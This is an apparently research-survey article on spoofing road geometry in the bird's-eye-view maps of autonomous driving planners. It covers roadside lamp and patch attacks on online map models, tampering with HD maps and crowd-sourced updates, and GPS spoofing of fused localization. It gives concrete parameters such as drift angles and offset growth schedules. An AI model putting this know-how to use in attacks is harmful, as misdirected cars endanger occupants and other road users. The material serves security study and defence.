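# Spoofing road and lane geometry in the bird's-eye-view maps used by autonomous driving policies

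## Bird's-eye-view maps and the planners that use them

A self-driving car needs the shape of the surrounding road to choose a path, and many driving systems store it in a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a top-down representation positioned relative to the car. The map shows the edges of the drivable surface, the lane lines and the route, and usually also other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The planner, the software that decides how the car moves, uses this map instead of the raw camera images. An error in the map therefore becomes an error in the plan, even if the sensors and the planner's code work correctly.

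Geometry spoofing means deliberately making the map's geometric layers show a false road shape. These layers are the drivable area, road boundaries, lane lines and centrelines (the lines along the middle of each lane). "Geometry spoofing" is not an established research term, and researchers publish the relevant work under other names, such as map tampering, attacks on lane detection, attacks on online map construction and attacks on trajectory prediction.

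Inventing a parked truck or hiding a pedestrian differs from spoofing road geometry. Such objects belong to other layers of the map, and a false one makes the planner brake or swerve within road limits it still has right, whereas a false road edge changes those limits. Some cases are less clear. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *VectorMapNet* that two traffic cones with a wire between them may indicate a road boundary, in which case moving the cones moves the boundary. The route is an instruction rather than a road shape, but navigation software usually draws it along the map's lanes, so false lanes can distort it too.

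Planners use the top-down view largely because it has a single scale. In a camera image, a metre of road in front of the bumper covers many pixels, while a metre 50 m away covers only a few. In a bird's-eye-view map, a metre is the same length everywhere, and the views from several cameras, the planned path and the road edges it must not cross all share one coordinate frame. The map also leaves out weather and lighting, which makes it a convenient input for machine learning.

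### Raster maps and vector maps

A raster map is a stack of images, called channels, that cover the same patch of ground and each show one kind of content. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) introduced Roach, a driving policy that reads a map of this form. Roach learned to drive through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its input measures 192 × 192 pixels and has 15 channels. One channel marks the drivable area, one the intended route, and one the lane lines, with solid lines in white and broken lines in grey. The other twelve show things that move or change. They draw vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as white boxes over a sequence of past frames. They also show the stop lines of traffic lights and the zones of stop signs, with a brightness that depends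 on the signal.

A small neural network converts this stack and six numbers describing the car's state, such as its speed and steering, directly into steering and acceleration. Roach produces no intermediate planned path that another module could compare with the road.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) built a newer policy on the same design but changed the map. Its ten channels show the road, the route, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs, speed signs, static objects and shoulder lanes. The road, lane-marking and shoulder channels are the geometric layers. CaRL draws the route only inside junctions, because the policy otherwise seemed to steer mostly by that channel. It shows each vehicle's speed by brightness instead of using past frames as Roach does.

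| | Roach | CaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 192 × 192 pixels | 256 × 256 pixels |
| Channels | 15 | 10 |
| View ahead | 30 m | 78 m |
| View behind | 8 m | 50 m |
| View to each side | 19 m | 64 m |
| Resolution | 5 pixels per metre | 2 pixels per metre |

Jaeger and colleagues widened the view because fast traffic appeared too late for the policy to react. The wider map has fewer pixels per metre, so if an attacker shifts a road edge by one metre, the edge moves five pixels in Roach's map but only two in CaRL's.

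A vector map stores the same road as lists of points. In the format that Liu and colleagues use, each element is a polyline, an ordered series of points joined by straight segments. Road boundaries separate the road from the pavement and can have any shape and length. Lane dividers are mostly straight. A pedestrian crossing is a polygon, which the map stores as a closed polyline. The order of the points gives each line a direction, which software can use to work out which side the drivable area is on.

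Suppose the right-hand edge of a road consists of the points (4, 0), (4, 10), (4, 20) and (9, 30), where the first number is the distance in metres to the right of the car and the second is the distance ahead. The edge runs straight for 20 m and then bends to the right. Changing the 9 to a 4 removes the bend. In a raster map, the same change requires repainting a wedge of pixels.

Liu and colleagues prefer vectors to pixels for reasons unrelated to security. Pixels of one class do not distinguish a left boundary from a right one, neighbouring pixels can contradict each other, and most planning and prediction software takes lines as input. Both forms remain in use, and an attack may work better on one than the other.

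### Where the geometric layers come from

The traditional source is a stored high-definition (HD) map, which records lanes and road edges to within centimetres. Companies build these maps offline by aligning sensor recordings and annotating the lines by hand. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says the maps are expensive to make and go out of date quickly. A stored map uses world coordinates, so the car needs localization, an estimate of its position and heading, to place the map around itself. The software subtracts the car's position from every stored point and rotates the result to match the heading. If either estimate is wrong, all the lines shift or turn together, even though the map file is correct. Liu and colleagues warn that this step can introduce errors of metres.

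Online map construction predicts the local map from the car's own sensors as it drives, so it doesn't need the stored file. *SatMap* (Mazumder, 2026) traces the method back to HDMapNet, which labelled the pixels of a BEV grid and then joined them into lines with hand-written rules. VectorMapNet dropped those rules. It roughly locates each map element and then predicts the element's points one at a time, each based on the points before it. MapTR, which Lou and colleagues attacked in most of their experiments, saves time by predicting all the points of all the elements in one step.

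MapTR uses a neural network to extract features from the images from the cameras around the car, then transfers these features to a BEV grid, by default 60 m long and 30 m wide. A decoder starts with a fixed number of candidate elements, more than a scene normally contains, each with a fixed number of points. In each of several layers, the candidates exchange information with one another, sample the grid features near their current points, and adjust those points. The decoder outputs coordinates for every candidate and a score for each class (boundary, divider or crossing). Candidates that correspond to nothing in the scene get low scores.

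During training, an algorithm pairs each real element with the candidate that fits it best, and the loss function penalizes the distance between paired points. The model may list an element's points in any order that gives the same shape, since a divider between two opposing lanes has no natural starting end. Candidates exchange information, which helps when a parked van hides part of the road. This exchange also makes the prediction of one road edge depend partly on the opposite edge, and roadside attacks can exploit that dependence.

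Later models combine the sources. MapTracker, for example, tracks map elements from frame to frame instead of predicting each frame from scratch. *MapGCLR* (2026) lists several methods that add an ordinary street map or an outdated HD map to the sensor data, and others that store what the car saw on earlier drives. If a car uses such a model, an error in a stored map could in principle affect the map it builds on board.

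The remaining source is a simulator, which is used for training. CARLA holds the exact position of every road edge, and both Roach and CaRL read maps drawn from this ground truth. Jaeger and colleagues call such planners "privileged" and expect that a perception system could supply the same inputs on a real car, though less accurately. The road layers in this training are always correct, so the policy gets no practice with misplaced road edges.

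### Planners and their dependence on the map

A classical planner searches or optimizes under rules that engineers wrote. Hybrid A*, which Lou and colleagues ran on maps from MapTR, builds a tree of short movements that a car can physically make. It throws out any movement that hits an obstacle or a road boundary and keeps extending the most promising branch until one reaches the goal. A false map's effect on such a planner is easy to trace. For example, a false boundary across the mouth of a side road cuts off every branch into that road, and the search ends without a path.

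A learned planner, or driving policy, is a trained model that outputs a trajectory or control commands. Some policies take an explicit BEV map as input. Roach and CaRL use a raster map, while PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which were trained to imitate recorded human driving, use a vector map and output a trajectory. None of them needs an explicit rule against crossing a line. Any tendency to stay within road edges comes from training, so finding out how much a false edge changes a policy's driving requires testing the policy, not just reading its code.

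End-to-end models learn every step from sensor data to trajectory, and many also predict a map as a side task. VAD, which Lou and colleagues tested, takes camera images and outputs both a vector map and the car's path for the next three seconds. An attack on the cameras disturbs features that the map and the path share, so errors in both do not prove that the wrong map caused the wrong path.

Much of the evidence on geometry spoofing comes from classical planners. It remains relevant because the best rule-based planners outscored the learned policy CaRL in tests by Jaeger and colleagues. On 36 CARLA routes, PDM-Lite scored 73 and CaRL scored 64 on a measure of the share of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. However, PDM-Lite also had advance information about which dangerous situations would occur. On nuPlan, a simulator based on real maps and recorded traffic, the rule-based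 PDM-Closed scored 92.1 and CaRL scored 90.6 when the other vehicles could react.

### How researchers test and score an attack

Attack studies differ in how much access to the model they assume the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker can only query the model and observe its outputs, or prepare the attack on another model and hope that it transfers to the target. Lou and colleagues used both settings. They optimized the pattern of a roadside patch with MapTR's gradients, and they chose the position of a flashlight by querying MapTR, with a limit of 400 queries per attack. The query-based attack still requires a copy of the model or a service that answers queries.

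Planners can be tested in open loop or closed loop. An open-loop test scores a plan against recorded driving. For VAD, Lou and colleagues used the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions. In a closed-loop test, as in the CARLA and nuPlan results above, the plan moves the car and so changes the planner's next input. An open-loop test of a spoofing attack can show that a plan leaves the road. It can't show whether the car would have corrected itself a second later with a better view of the edge, or drifted into a position from which the next plan was worse.

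For the map itself, the basic measure is the Chamfer distance between a predicted line and a real one. Let P and Q be the two sets of points. The directed distance from P to Q is the average, over the points of P, of the distance to the nearest point of Q:

d(P→Q) = (1/|P|) · Σ min ‖p − q‖, with the sum over all p in P and the minimum over all q in Q.

The Chamfer distance averages the two directions:

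D(P, Q) = ½ · [d(P→Q) + d(Q→P)]

Some versions add the two directions without halving. Suppose a real right-hand edge Q has the points (4, 0), (4, 10) and (4, 20), and a predicted edge P has (4, 0), (4, 10) and (6.4, 20). The nearest-point distances are 0, 0 and 2.4 m in both directions, so each average is 0.8 m, and so is D. Averaging dilutes the local error, since the predicted edge is off by 2.4 m, more than the width of most cars, at a distance of 20 m. The measure also ignores the order of the points, so a line with the right points in reverse order still scores zero.

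Average precision (AP) turns these distances into a score for the map. The evaluation takes the predicted elements of one class in descending order of confidence and counts a prediction as correct if its Chamfer distance to a still unmatched real element is below a threshold. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, recall is the share of real elements found so far, and AP is the average precision over all levels of recall. Evaluations usually repeat this at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m and take the mean. The edge in the example fails at 0.5 m and passes at the other two thresholds.

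The mAP is the mean AP over the classes. Lou and colleagues measured AP on 100 frames from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. With no attack, it was 48.9% for road boundaries, 54.2% for dividers and 38.2% for crossings, for an mAP of 47.1%. They had picked frames with forks, merges and similar layouts, which are hard for MapTR.

Two further measures concern the plan. The unreachable-goal rate is the share of scenes in which the planner finds no valid path to at least one goal. The unsafe-trajectory rate is the share of scenes in which at least one planned path crosses a real road boundary. Lou and colleagues computed both with Hybrid A* on single frames, so no car moved. The rates were 27% and 10% without interference, so only the increase above those figures measures an attack's effect. Both measures are also coarse, because a scene with one blocked goal counts as much as a scene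 with every goal blocked, and a path that clips a kerb counts as much as one that leaves the road entirely.

An attack that lowers AP less can still make more planned paths unsafe. In one comparison from the same experiments, a general-purpose search for flashlight positions lowered the AP for boundaries to 45.9%, and planned paths crossed a real boundary in 21% of scenes. With positions chosen by Lou and colleagues' method, the AP was slightly higher, at 46.2%, but planned paths crossed a real boundary in 27% of scenes.

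## Kinds of false road geometry and their effect on the planned path

In mathematical terms, a planner is a function of four inputs: the geometric layers G, the other road users A, the route R, and the car's own state s, such as its speed and steering angle. Its output τ is a trajectory or a control command:

τ = π(G, A, R, s)

An attacker who spoofs geometry replaces G with a false version G′ and leaves the other inputs alone. The attacker picks G′ from a permitted set P(G), the false maps that the attacker can produce without giving the attack away. Let J(τ) be a number that gets smaller as the plan gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attack is then a search for

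G* = argmin J(π(G′, A, R, s)), over all G′ in P(G).

An attacker who wants to send the car off the road, for example, could set J to the negative of the fraction of the planned path that lies outside the real drivable area. The false map affects only the planner's output, and the harm depends on the real road, which has not changed.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, ran a similar search on trajectory predictors, models that use a nearby vehicle's recent path, the lanes around it and the surrounding vehicles to forecast where it will drive. They edited the lanes until the forecast left the edited road, which they counted as a failure because they treated the edited scene as a real place that the model had not encountered before. In a spoofing attack, however, the edited road doesn't exist, so a planner fails by following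 it.

An attacker at the roadside can't choose G′ directly, so Lou and colleagues search for a flashlight position or patch pattern that makes the map model's output match a false boundary chosen in advance. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does the same with near-infrared lamps, which cameras register but people barely notice. If two placements work equally well, it picks the one with fewer lamps. Both searches score the map rather than the planned path, so they change the path only if the planner responds to the misplaced boundary.

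### Edits that still look like a road

Attacks on image classifiers often limit how much each pixel may change. In a BEV raster, this limit permits faint specks and ragged edges all over the image, which ordinary map-drawing software doesn't produce. A threshold or a smoothing filter can remove much of this noise. A geometric constraint limits the shape of the road instead. An edge may move by many pixels, as long as it stays continuous, the lanes keep a normal width and a car could drive the bends. A check for odd-looking maps is then unlikely to flag the false road, because a real road could have the same shape.

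Bahari and colleagues' edits are a good example of such a set. They move each lane point sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it is. A point x metres ahead and y metres to the side goes to y + f(x − b), where f is zero for negative values and b is 5 m. The road beside and behind the vehicle therefore stays as it was. They use three forms of f:

- A smooth turn bends the road once. With the settings they illustrate, f(u) = 0.002u³ for the first 10 m, after which the road continues straight in its new direction. The road has moved 2 m sideways at the end of the bend and then leaves at about 31° to its old direction.
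- A double turn subtracts a delayed copy of the same bend. With a delay of 10 m, the road ends up parallel to its old course but 6 m to one side.
- A ripple makes the road swing from side to side like a cosine wave.

The same function works on a raster if it moves each pixel and keeps the pixel's colour.

Bahari and colleagues also require that a car could physically drive the resulting road. The highest speed in a bend is v = √(μgR), where R is the radius, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.7. The smooth turn above has a minimum radius of about 13 m, so a car could take it at up to roughly 9 m/s. When the recorded vehicle was going too fast for the new bend, they slowed its approach. A spoofer can't slow the real car in advance, so a false bend too tight for the car's current speed is more likely to cause hard braking than a turn.

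To check that their edited roads were realistic, they searched street maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar layouts and found real places where a predictor also failed. Because the edits resemble real roads, a defender can't easily reject them on shape alone and needs other evidence about the road at that spot.

### The edits and the harm they cause

The path errors in the table assume a planner that drives along the middle of the space between the edges in its map.

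| Edit | Expected path error | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the map sideways by d | d along the whole path | Leaving the road or entering the oncoming lane |
| Rotate the map around the car by an angle θ | D · tan θ at distance D ahead | The same, but further ahead |
| Narrow the road | Half the distance that one edge moves; none if both move equally | A needless stop, or a path too close to the other edge |
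| Widen the road | Half the distance that one edge moves; none if both move equally | Leaving the road |
| Straighten a turn | Grows with distance past the start of the turn | A missed turn, or leaving the road on a bend |
| Move a turn earlier by e | e to the side, after a right-angle turn | Hitting the kerb or entering the oncoming lane |
| Delete a boundary | None until the planner uses the extra space | Leaving the road or entering the oncoming lane |
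| Add a boundary | A detour or a stop | A needless stop or a missed turn |

A shift or a rotation moves all the lines together and leaves every lane width and bend intact, so no test of the road's shape can detect it. Using common widths for cars, lanes and road shoulders, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Drift with Devil* that a car leaves the pavement at a sideways error of a little over 0.9 m and drives in the oncoming lane at over 2.4 m. A rotation of 2° produces an error of about 1 m at a distance of 30 m and 2.1 m at 60 m, although the map beside the car still looks almost right.

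Changing the width moves the centre of the road less, but it changes how much room the planner has. If an attacker moves both edges of a 3.5 m lane inwards by 0.8 m, the remaining gap is exactly as wide as a 1.9 m car, and a planner that keeps any safety margin will stop. Moving both edges outwards equally may have no effect on an empty road, but it becomes dangerous when the car swerves around a parked van onto pavement that the map shows as road.

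Straightening a turn in the map affects the planned path differently at a junction and on a bend. At a junction, the car can usually drive straight on, so it misses its turn or stops because the route leads where the map has no road. Lou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could profit from this by removing the entrance to a business's car park from the map. On a bend, there may be no road straight ahead. The gap between a straight path and a bend of radius R is roughly x²/(2R) after x metres, which for a 50 m radius is about 4 m after 20 m. Hu and colleagues build their straightened boundary by following the real one up to the start of the turn, then continuing parallel to the straight edge on the other side, at a distance equal to the road's average width.

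Moving a turn earlier makes the map show road where there is none. If a right-angle turn appears 2 m too early, the whole planned path moves back by 2 m, and the car ends up 2 m to one side of where it should be after the turn. Where traffic drives on the right, an early right turn cuts across the near kerb, and an early left turn takes the car towards the oncoming lane of the side road. Researchers have used roadside lights to make turns appear straightened or early in the map. Lou and colleagues add that either attack may cause sudden braking or a sudden lane change if it starts while the car is turning.

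Deleting a line matters most when the line separates opposing traffic. Without the divider, a two-way road with 3.5 m lanes looks like one lane 7 m wide. A planner that keeps to the middle of its lane would move 1.75 m to the side and drive along the real dividing line. If the attacker deletes an outer edge, a classical planner may take a shortcut over the pavement because its rules no longer forbid it.

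A false boundary across the lane leaves no valid path, so the car usually stops. This can be dangerous because the driver behind has no reason to expect it. Shen and colleagues put the average reaction time of human drivers at over 2 s, so a car following at 10 m/s travels more than 20 m before it starts to brake. A false boundary running along the lane effectively narrows it.

### A one-metre drift in Roach's map

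Suppose an attacker makes both road edges in Roach's map drift to the right, from no error beside the car to 1 m of error 30 m ahead. At 5 pixels per metre, the error grows to 5 pixels over 150 rows. Each edge sweeps over a triangle of ½ × 5 × 150 = 375 pixels, so the two edges change about 750 of the 36,864 pixels in the road channel, or 2%. Each edge moves sideways in one-pixel steps about 6 m apart. Flipping the same number of pixels at random would leave the edges roughly where they were. In CaRL's coarser map, the same drift changes only about 120 of 65,536 pixels, or 0.2%.

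A planner that follows the false centre turns right by arctan(1/30), or 1.9°. At 10 m/s the car covers 30 m in 3 s and is then 1 m off centre. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of room on each side, so it crosses the line after 24 m, or 2.4 s. An open-loop test that averages the error over the three seconds would give only 0.5 m, less than the 0.8 m available.

The calculation assumes a straight road, a constant speed and a car that starts in the middle of its lane. It also assumes that the planner follows the false centre exactly, that the car changes direction at once, and that the false edges stay fixed to the world. Finally, it treats the car's body as parallel to the lane. In reality, the car turns slightly, which brings the front corner of a 4.5 m car about 7 cm closer to the line, so it crosses the line a little sooner.

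The speed is also an assumption. Zhang and colleagues trained Roach to drive at no more than 6 m/s, and at that speed the crossing takes 4 s. Roach might not follow the false edges, because its map also contains a route.

### Bounded and accumulating error

The example covers a single false shape, but in closed-loop driving, the total error also depends on how that shape changes from one map to the next.

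If the false shape is fixed to the world, like a wrong line in a stored map file, the size of the edit limits the car's error. The car moves towards the false lane and stops drifting once it gets there. If the attacker has moved the lane by 1 m, the car ends up 1 m off centre, perhaps with a small overshoot, however long it drives there. This can still be dangerous, since 0.8 m was enough to cross the line.

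An attacker could also redraw the false shape relative to the car in every new map. Suppose each map shows the real edges beside the car but adds the same drift ahead, reaching 1 m at 30 m. A constant error in the car's estimated heading has nearly the same effect. Let y be the car's distance to the right of the real lane centre, and assume that the planner steers towards a point on the false centre L metres ahead. That point lies L/30 metres to the right of the real centre, so for each metre forward the car moves to the right by about

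(L/30 − y) / L metres.

This movement stops when the car's offset from centre, y, reaches L/30, where L is how far ahead the planner aims. The car settles 1 m off centre if the planner aims 30 m ahead, and 0.33 m if it aims 10 m ahead. The error stays bounded because the edges beside the car still show how far it has moved, so the planner steers back.

The attacker can remove this correction by drawing the false lane so that the car always appears to be in the middle of it. The term y then drops out of the formula. If the drift keeps its angle to the real road, the car moves 1 m sideways for every 30 m forward. At 10 m/s it is 2.4 m off centre after 7.2 s, and nothing in the geometric layers corrects the error.

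A constant offset in the car's estimated position gives a bounded error, while a growing offset keeps pulling the car off course. Shen and colleagues measured both in tests of GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals. They tested localization software from Baidu that combines GPS with other sensors. On a real driving trace, even among the strongest attacks, 71% moved the estimated position by less than 0.5 m. In a few cases, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 m.

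In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker waits for these vulnerable moments. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives example settings. The attacker first holds the false GPS position at a constant 0.5 m to one side. Once the car has physically moved by more than 0.3 m, the attacker multiplies the offset by 1.2 every second, which puts the false signal more than 2.4 m off after nine seconds.

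An attacker has to do more to make errors accumulate. In Shen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker follows the victim in another car and tracks its position in real time. Lou and colleagues' attacker can prepare everything in advance and doesn't need to track the car, but the car is affected only while the lamp or patch is in its view.

### What resists a false edge

The attack changes only G, so the planner's other inputs may contradict the false road. For a policy like Roach, the route is probably the most influential of these inputs. Zhang and colleagues' training reward subtracted 0.5 for every metre between the car and the centre of the route's lane, and a training run ended if that distance exceeded 3.5 m. The reward had no separate term for staying within the drivable area. It therefore favours following the route much more than following the road edges, which fits the reliance on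 the route channel that Jaeger and colleagues suspected. Moving only the edges might therefore achieve little. Bending the route band in the same way would change about another 750 pixels, unless false lanes in a stored map have already bent it.

Other vehicles can also reveal that a map is false. Bahari and colleagues edited the positions of surrounding vehicles as well as the lanes, so the traffic in their scenes still fitted the road. A spoofer can't move real traffic, so if the map shows a false boundary across a side road, the planner may also receive the positions of cars driving through it. A learned planner could use this contradiction, but a classical planner that treats every boundary as a wall will not. A drift of 1 m may not look contradictory, because a car 1 m off centre could just have a careless driver. On an empty road, the planner has no traffic to compare with the map.

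The car's past motion can also weaken the effect of a false edit. The predictors that Bahari and colleagues tested often continued a vehicle's past path when the edited road turned away from it. The team could alter more than 60% of the scenes so that the forecast left the edited road, but a rule-based model that followed lane centres almost never left it. Spoofing reverses this ranking, because the lane follower would follow a false bend, while a model that relies on past motion might continue straight and happen to stay on the real road. It would also miss a real bend. *Stay on Track* (2023) reduced off-road forecasts in these tests by over 90% with a wrapper that ties the forecast to the mapped road, which probably makes the forecast more dependent on the map being true.

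If the car builds its map on board, the attacker also has to keep the model from using the parts of the road that remain visible. Hu and colleagues found that disturbing one boundary of a turn sometimes failed because the model reconstructed the turn from another boundary, so they added a second lamp.

A separate collision check that uses the sensors directly and can brake independently of the planner protects against some of the results, such as hitting a wall or a parked vehicle. But Shen and colleagues point out that highly automated cars use perception software to detect obstacles and rely on localization to detect when the car is leaving its road. They warn that using cameras or ultrasonic sensors for collision avoidance would not prevent the car from driving over a kerb or off the edge of a raised highway. An empty oncoming lane also contains no obstacle to detect, and if another vehicle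 then appears, braking can't stop that vehicle from hitting the car.

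## False geometry from stored maps and position errors

A stored map can mislead a planner in two ways. An attacker with access to the map at some point between the survey and the car may have altered it, so that a lane in the file no longer matches the lane on the ground. Or the map may be correct but the car's localization wrong, so the software draws every line in the wrong place around the car. An attacker can cause this second error just by interfering with the sensors that estimate the car's position.

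### From the survey to the planner

Survey vehicles collect the data for an HD map using cameras, satellite receivers and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A supplier turns the recordings into a map, servers send the map and its updates to the cars, and each car stores a copy for its planner. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps.

| Point of attack | Possible method | Access needed | Cars affected |
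|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | False road markings, or false signals to the survey vehicle's sensors | The roadside while the vehicle passes | All cars that use the map |
| Supplier | Edited lanes in the master map | An insider's account, or a break-in at the supplier or a contractor | All cars that use the map |
| Update channel | A false update | A distribution server, or the right to submit map data | All cars that install the update |
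| Vehicle storage | An overwritten map file | The car's own computer | Usually one |
| Planner input | A false position, which misplaces a correct map | The area around the car, to transmit false signals | Usually one |

Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *WIP* (for "work in progress"), consider how an attacker could tamper with a map through the supply chain, the update process or openly editable maps, without access to the car's internal computers. Several companies and public agencies may maintain an HD map together, and a break-in at any one could put false lanes into every copy. In the update process, an attacker could submit false sensor data or paint false markings for mapping vehicles to record. Some HD maps also draw on OpenStreetMap, a public street map that anyone can edit. Public street maps like this rarely give lane edges to the centimetre, though, so an edit is more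 likely to change which streets connect than where a kerb lies.

The same study classifies attacks by the feature the attacker changes. Adding, deleting or reshaping a lane, or moving its centreline, can send a car into the wrong lane. A changed lane direction can produce the wrong route, and a false speed limit can cause unsafe acceleration or braking. Altered signs and invented traffic jams belong to other layers of the map. The attacker could also alter the point cloud, a stored 3D scan that the car compares with its lidar readings to find its position. This would disrupt localization, so the car could also misplace lanes that nobody has edited.

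How long a false lane lasts depends on how often the supplier replaces the map layer that contains it. Sato and colleagues cite industry figures showing that suppliers update lane geometry every few days to weeks and the base map every few weeks to months. A new survey would remove the false lane, but an attacker inside the supplier could put it back.

### Widened lanes in Autoware

Sato and colleagues widened a lane in a map file and let a simulated car drive on it to measure the effect of this kind of tampering. They used Autoware, an open-source driving system, with the 3D driving simulator AWSIM and an open map of Nishi-Shinjuku in Tokyo. They used a map editor to change one lane segment, 57 m long and about 3.0 m wide, at an intersection. The car started just before the segment and had to reach a destination beyond the intersection.

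They used the Fréchet distance to compare each path with the path from the unaltered map. If one person walked along each path from start to finish without turning back, and both adjusted their speed to stay as close together as possible, the Fréchet distance would be the largest gap between them. The Chamfer distance instead averages the distances between nearest points on the two paths. The driven distances in the table are means of three runs.

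| Lane width in the map | Planned path: distance from original | Driven path: distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | The car stopped early |

The simulated car was 1.895 m wide, which leaves about 0.55 m on each side in a 3.0 m lane. The team set the limit for a safe deviation at 0.5 m. Measured at five fixed points along the segment, the planned path's deviation exceeded this limit once the lane was wider than 4.0 m. The Fréchet distance exceeded it even at a lane width of 3.5 m, presumably because the largest deviation was between those points.

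Each additional half metre of lane width moved the planned path by about a quarter of a metre, as would happen if only one edge moved and the planner kept to the middle of the lane. However, all four planned distances are about 0.27 m larger than this rule predicts for a lane originally 3.0 m wide, and the study doesn't explain the offset.

At 5.0 m, the car stopped before its destination because the planned path was unrealistic. Sato and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to change the width gradually to steer the car to a particular place. In another test, they extended the lane into the oncoming lane and added a centreline that led smoothly into it. The car followed this line closely, so a false centreline gives an attacker more direct control than a false edge.

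The experiment is a proof of concept. The team edited the map file themselves rather than breaking into a supplier, a server or a car, so the results don't show how hard it would be to deliver a false map. The team tested one driving system, one map format and one segment, and measured distances rather than collisions. Sato and colleagues note that a real car's cameras and lidar might compensate for part of the error, though less in snow, on roads with faded markings or at intersections with broken lines. Cars that rely mainly on live perception, such as Tesla's, would probably be less affected. Autoware plans in separate, engineered stages, so a learned policy might respond differently.

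### False reports in crowd-sourced maps

Some map services collect updates from the sensors of ordinary cars. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey, warns, without testing the attack, that a fleet of vehicles could trigger a false update by sending false data about one area. The update would then reach the other cars that use the service.

The number of false reports an attacker needs depends on how the service merges reports. Suppose eight honest cars report a lane line correctly and two false reports place it 2 m to the right. If the service averages the reported positions, the line in the shared map moves by 0.4 m. If it uses the median, the line stays where it is as long as honest reports are in the majority.

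An attacker may be able to create a false majority without owning the cars. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested this kind of attack on Waze, a navigation service that collects traffic reports from drivers' phones. A single software-simulated device could report false congestion and accidents and make Waze automatically reroute other users. The team also found ways to create many such devices. Their attack changed traffic information but not lane geometry. A service that requires camera or lidar recordings with each report would probably be harder to deceive, because the recordings would have to match the location.

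An attacker who puts false markings on the real road doesn't need fake cars, because honest cars would all record the same false line. Roadside interference might also work. Lou and colleagues used a lamp and a printed patch to make a real test car's map model draw false boundaries, but they didn't upload the result to a shared map. To change that map, a lamp would have to mislead enough cars to outweigh the ones that passed while it was off.

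Attacks on lidar surveys have had limited effects so far. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fukunaga and colleagues corrupted a point-cloud map with randomly chosen false laser returns, but acknowledged that this caused no major error forwards or sideways. Each of these studies demonstrates at most one step in getting a false lane from an upload into another car's planner.

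### A correct map in the wrong place

Together, errors in the estimated position and heading displace each map point by an amount that depends on its distance from the car. Suppose a map point is really d metres straight ahead. The estimated position is e metres to the left of the real one, and the estimated heading points too far to the left by an angle θ. Measured from the estimated position, but still along the car's real heading, the point is d metres ahead and e metres to the right. Rotating these coordinates to match the estimated heading gives a sideways position of

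y′ = e cos θ + d sin θ.

For a small angle in radians, cos θ is close to 1 and sin θ is close to θ. The point therefore appears too far to the right by about

e + dθ.

Lane lines on either side of the car are displaced by nearly the same amount. With e = 0.3 m and θ = 1°, or 0.0175 radians, the map is off by 0.47 m at a distance of 10 m, 0.82 m at 30 m and 1.35 m at 60 m. If the heading error has the opposite sign, the two errors cancel about 17 m ahead, and beyond that the lines appear too far to the left. A check that compares the map with the road at only one distance could therefore miss a large error elsewhere. A misaligned camera can rotate a map built on board in much the same way.

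The formula leaves out position errors along the road. These matter little on a straight road, but before a junction they make the turn appear too early or too late by the full amount of the error.

The car drifts in the opposite direction to the error in its estimated position. If the car is in the middle of its lane but the estimate puts it 1 m to the left, the controller steers right. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* explains that controllers make such corrections at a high rate, for example 100 times a second. The estimated position is soon back in the middle of the lane, while the real car is 1 m to the right of the middle.

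### GPS spoofing against combined sensors

Self-driving cars rarely rely on GPS alone. The Baidu software that Shen and colleagues attacked in 2020 combines it with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation, and with lidar positions, which come from matching laser scans to a stored map. A Kalman filter merges these sources. It keeps an estimate of the position together with the estimate's uncertainty. In one dimension, if the estimate x has variance P and a new measurement z has variance R, the filter calculates

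K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x).

The gain K is the share of the difference that the filter accepts. If (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds a limit, usually 3.841, the filter treats the measurement as an outlier and discards it or uses only part of it.

An invented example shows why uncertainty in the position estimate helps the attacker. Suppose GPS readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the estimate's standard deviation is 0.05 m, K is 0.2 and the filter fully accepts readings up to 0.22 m away, so one false reading can move the estimate by 0.044 m. If the estimate's standard deviation is 0.2 m, K rises to 0.8, the accepted range rises to 0.44 m, and one false reading can move the estimate by 0.35 m, eight times as far.

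In Baidu's system, five lidar positions arrive between one GPS reading and the next, and they normally correct the error from a false GPS reading. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging series of ten false readings. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the series they found shifted the position estimate by at most 0.076 m. On a real drive, the shift exceeded 2 m in 14% of the ten-second periods they tested. In those cases the estimate had moved so far towards the false GPS positions that the lidar positions failed the outlier test, and the filter stopped correcting itself. The team calls this the take-over effect. It was most closely associated with high uncertainty in the lidar positions and in the filter's own estimate.

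The researchers tested FusionRipper, which applies a constant and then growing false offset, on six recorded drives, one from Baidu and five from a public research data set. An attack succeeded if the position error was large enough to put the car off the pavement or in the oncoming lane. On highways, this takes an error of 1.945 m to leave the pavement and 2.855 m to enter the oncoming lane. Both distances are smaller on local roads.

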